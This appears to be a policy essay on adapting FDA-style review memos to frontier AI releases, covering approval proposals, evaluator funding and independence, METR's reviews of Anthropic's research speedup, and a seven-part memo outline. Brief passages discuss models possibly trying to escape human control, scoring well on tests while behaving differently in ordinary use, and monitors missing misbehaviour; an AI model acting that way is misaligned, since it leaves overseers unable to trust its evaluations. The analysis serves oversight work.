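"An FDA for AI?", a 2024 paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines approval regulation, in which a company can't sell a product until a government agency accepts the results of required experiments. The paper concludes that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly, because it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, many companies help build and deploy each one, and nobody knows enough about the worst harms to estimate how likely they are.

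The AI Now Institute considers FDA-style documentation a big improvement on current practice, even without the rest of FDA-style regulation. It finds that this kind of regulation fits best where someone uses a model for a particular task, because a regulator can then test whether the product is safe and works. For the general-purpose model underneath, a regulator may be unable to list the possible harms in advance, and the institute thinks financial regulation may be a better guide. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

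*Certified Safe* does propose approval of frontier models. Its main template is the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs.

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a computing threshold first applies for permission. It describes the model, estimates how its abilities will develop and agrees to security measures.

2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.

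3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card with the conditions of use.

This order has a clear advantage over current system cards, because the developer can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the scores. By the proposal's own account, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them.

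In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists made a narrower proposal for the classified cyber tests under the June executive order. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the government's assessments. These centers don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

Developers have their own proposals. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a federal law requiring regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed framework for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments.

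Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggests letting the government block training or releases, and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. A government decision on whether to block a release would be close to an FDA decision on whether to approve a drug.

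### Would big companies benefit?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. Large developers can spread the fixed costs of compliance over one family of models, but Sacks argues that this doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

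Sacks is right about fixed costs. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, also finds that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug makers. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A startup couldn't match that spending if it became standard.

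A law could exempt small models by setting a computing threshold, as *Certified Safe* proposes. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A high threshold addresses Sacks's objection but leaves some dangerous models outside the system.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The threat of lawsuits can make a company careful even if no agency has to approve its models. But lawsuits usually follow harm, and the AI Now Institute warns that it is hard to prove that an AI system caused a particular harm. A public memo would help by recording what the developer knew when it released the model, though developers' lawyers may resist it for that reason.

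### Objections to borrowing the review

An FDA review explains the agency's decision. No agency approves AI models, but someone at the company decides whether to release each one and can explain why. A company can also decide to hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer's memo would lack the FDA's authority, but it would at least show readers who took responsibility for the decision.

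Public release may also be the wrong decision for the memo to explain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A developer could write a memo when it first lets staff use a model, then update the memo for the public release.

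AI also lacks settled endpoints, the outcomes a drug trial measures to decide whether a treatment works. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, considers this a serious problem for audits. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no accepted way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. It adds that companies' claims about this risk are often too vague to check, and that training may have taught models to do well on the available tests. Cotra would put more effort into producing evidence than into verifying claims.

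Her argument is a good reason not to treat a memo as a certificate of safety, but a weaker reason not to write one. The FDA's reviewers also lacked a reliable endpoint for eteplirsen, because nobody knew how much dystrophin a boy needed, and their written disagreement was most useful in that situation. Reviewers can already check the results of hacking tests. For loss of control, an honest reviewer may have to conclude that the evidence is too weak to estimate the risk.

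Speed is a practical difficulty, because a reviewer who starts from scratch after each release will usually be late. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out on 5 November, 113 days later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 113 days after GPT-6 Astra.

Embedded evaluators could start during training, and a memo on an update could cover only what had changed. Companies could also allow more time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Two weeks might be enough for a reviewer who already knows the system to review an update, but not for a full assessment. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would be more realistic.

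Attackers could also learn from detailed results, but a memo of a few pages can leave out the methods and give only the conclusion, the size of the main effect and the reviewer's confidence.

### Who pays the reviewer

The FDA is an imperfect model of independence. The AI Now Institute reports that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies whose fees help pay for its reviews. The institute thinks this gives the industry leverage, and it also criticizes the movement of staff between the agency and the companies it regulates. Politics also affects the FDA, which reversed its policy on expert hearings within about a year as its leaders changed.

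But a sponsor can't choose its FDA reviewer or dismiss one it dislikes. Evaluators of AI models have less protection.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who could end the work |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Taxpayers and the drug industry | The US government |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | The US government |
| Research centers proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | Taxpayers | The US government |
| METR at Anthropic | Other funders, with free computing from Anthropic | Anthropic |
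| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic |

Anthropic admits that its arrangement with Accenture is not ideal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. A pool would stop a developer from punishing one evaluator by cutting off its fees. Government funding would also prevent this, but it wouldn't protect an evaluator from the government, as the halt to CAISI's reports shows.

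Reviewers face some pressure whatever their source of funding. The FDA partly addresses this by publishing each reviewer's final text, so readers can see when a senior official overruled the staff. This practice doesn't depend on how the agency gets its money, and it would be useful for AI reviewers with any of the funders in the table.

### METR's reviews of November 2026

Two METR publications from 5 November come closest to an FDA review memo for AI. They concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This speedup is a risk because models that quickly build better models could improve faster than the company's safeguards.

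METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review states both conclusions in a single sentence near the top, after explaining Anthropic's right to redact.

The companion assessment contains the kind of re-analysis an FDA statistician does. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including an index of the models' abilities based on benchmark scores.

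| Analysis of growth in the index since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The acceleration would be almost zero at 1.1 and dramatic at 2.9, so a reader who saw only the main estimate and its interval would be too confident. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

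The whole assessment took about half a year of one person's time, a small amount of work for a company of Anthropic's size. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can follow METR's reasoning but can't fully check it.

### An outline of a memo

The following outline illustrates a two-to-four-page memo, using GPT-6 Astra as the example. The developer's full system card would still contain the details.

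1. **Decision and decision-maker.** Give the exact version, who may use it, the date, and the name or job title of the person who decided. For Astra, this would be the public release of a model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

2. **Evidence seen and not seen.** List the data, model versions and staff the reviewer had access to, then every request the developer refused. Readers of an Astra memo would want to know whether the reviewer had read the transcripts of the browser and kernel attacks or only OpenAI's account of them.

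3. **Independent re-analysis.** Recalculate the one or two results that matter most to the decision. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, for example, the monitors could have missed some misbehavior. If a reviewer reads 300 unflagged tasks at random and finds none, the true rate among the unflagged tasks is probably below about 1%, which could still mean more than 500 tasks.

4. **Main uncertainty.** Name the doubt most likely to overturn the decision, and the result that would do it. For Astra, the doubt is whether the model behaves as well in ordinary use as in tests.

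5. **Dissent and its resolution.** Print each objection in the dissenter's own words, followed by the decision-maker's reply. If there was no dissent, say how many people had the chance to object in writing. Silence from twelve specialists who each had to sign means more than silence from staff whom nobody asked.

6. **Conditions of release.** List the safeguards that must stay in place, who checks them, and what would make the company restrict or withdraw the model. OpenAI might have promised to reopen its decision if outside tests found Astra worse than earlier models at staying within its authority. UK AISI's later finding on supply-chain attacks would probably have triggered that promise.

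7. **Reasons for each redaction.** Number the gaps and give a reason for each, such as misuse or a trade secret. Add who has read the missing text and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR (2026) did something similar when it judged Anthropic's redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report against four stated criteria.

If the memo has to be short, the fourth item should get the most space, because a developer that can't name any result that would change its mind probably hasn't finished making the decision.

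### Who could write each part

Most of the memo needs no new law. The table refers to the United States.

| Part | Who could write it now | What a change of practice could add | What needs new legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Developer | The name or title of the decision-maker | A government decision to explain |
| Evidence | Outside evaluator or institute | A list of refused requests | A right to demand the evidence |
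| Re-analysis | Outside evaluator or institute, if the developer shares its data | Full transcripts for the reviewer | A right to those transcripts |
| Main uncertainty | Any of the three | The result that would reverse the decision | Nothing |
| Dissent | Developer for its staff, evaluator for its own | Unedited objections, with replies | A ban on altering them |
| Conditions | Developer | Review dates and grounds for withdrawal | An agency that can impose and enforce them |
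| Redactions | Developer, with the reviewer's comments | A numbered list with reasons | An outside body that can overrule them |

The EU mainly lacks a requirement that the AI Office publish its assessment. In California, a large developer could make its release conditions partly enforceable under existing law by writing them into its safety framework.

Customers could also push developers to change their practices. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defense in medicine, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for an FDA-approved drug. Similarly, a bank or hospital could ask for a signed memo before buying access to a model, and an insurer could ask for one before covering its use.

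New federal powers are harder to predict. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation had largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. The White House may still oppose them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would let a state require a memo even if Congress did not.

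### How a memo could be hollow

A developer could fill in all seven parts and still tell readers very little, most easily by choosing a reviewer who is unlikely to object. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, including no equity in the company they evaluate. This excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses among the remaining evaluators.

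In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that even METR fails the test because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it shares a research center with some of them, and it has too few people. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR disclosed the social ties and the shared building.

METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In May METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, and in November it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. A captive reviewer would be unlikely to publish either finding. But Gyges is right about access, because METR's honesty doesn't stop a company from replacing it with a more agreeable evaluator. Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible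 so that other scientists can notice when an evaluator is too friendly.

A memo can also mislead with an accurate sentence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private report METR read. The public version said that AI had produced a speedup, but "not yet by a factor of 2". That may have been true, but it left out that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

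Dissent can disappear in a similar way. Suppose two of five reviewers think a model has crossed a threshold. Their manager could ask them to soften the draft until all five can sign it, and the final memo would truthfully report no disagreement. Brinsa writes that "most METR staff" on the assessment judged Anthropic to be moving about twice as fast, so readers can at least see that the view may not have been unanimous. A memo should also give the minority's estimate and reasons.

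The FDA's rule against altering a final review wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover drafts. A developer could instead have each reviewer write a one-paragraph conclusion before the group meets, and attach all of them to the memo. To guard against later changes, the reviewers could leave a dated copy of the memo with an outside body before management reads it. If the published version differed, that body could report the change without revealing secrets.
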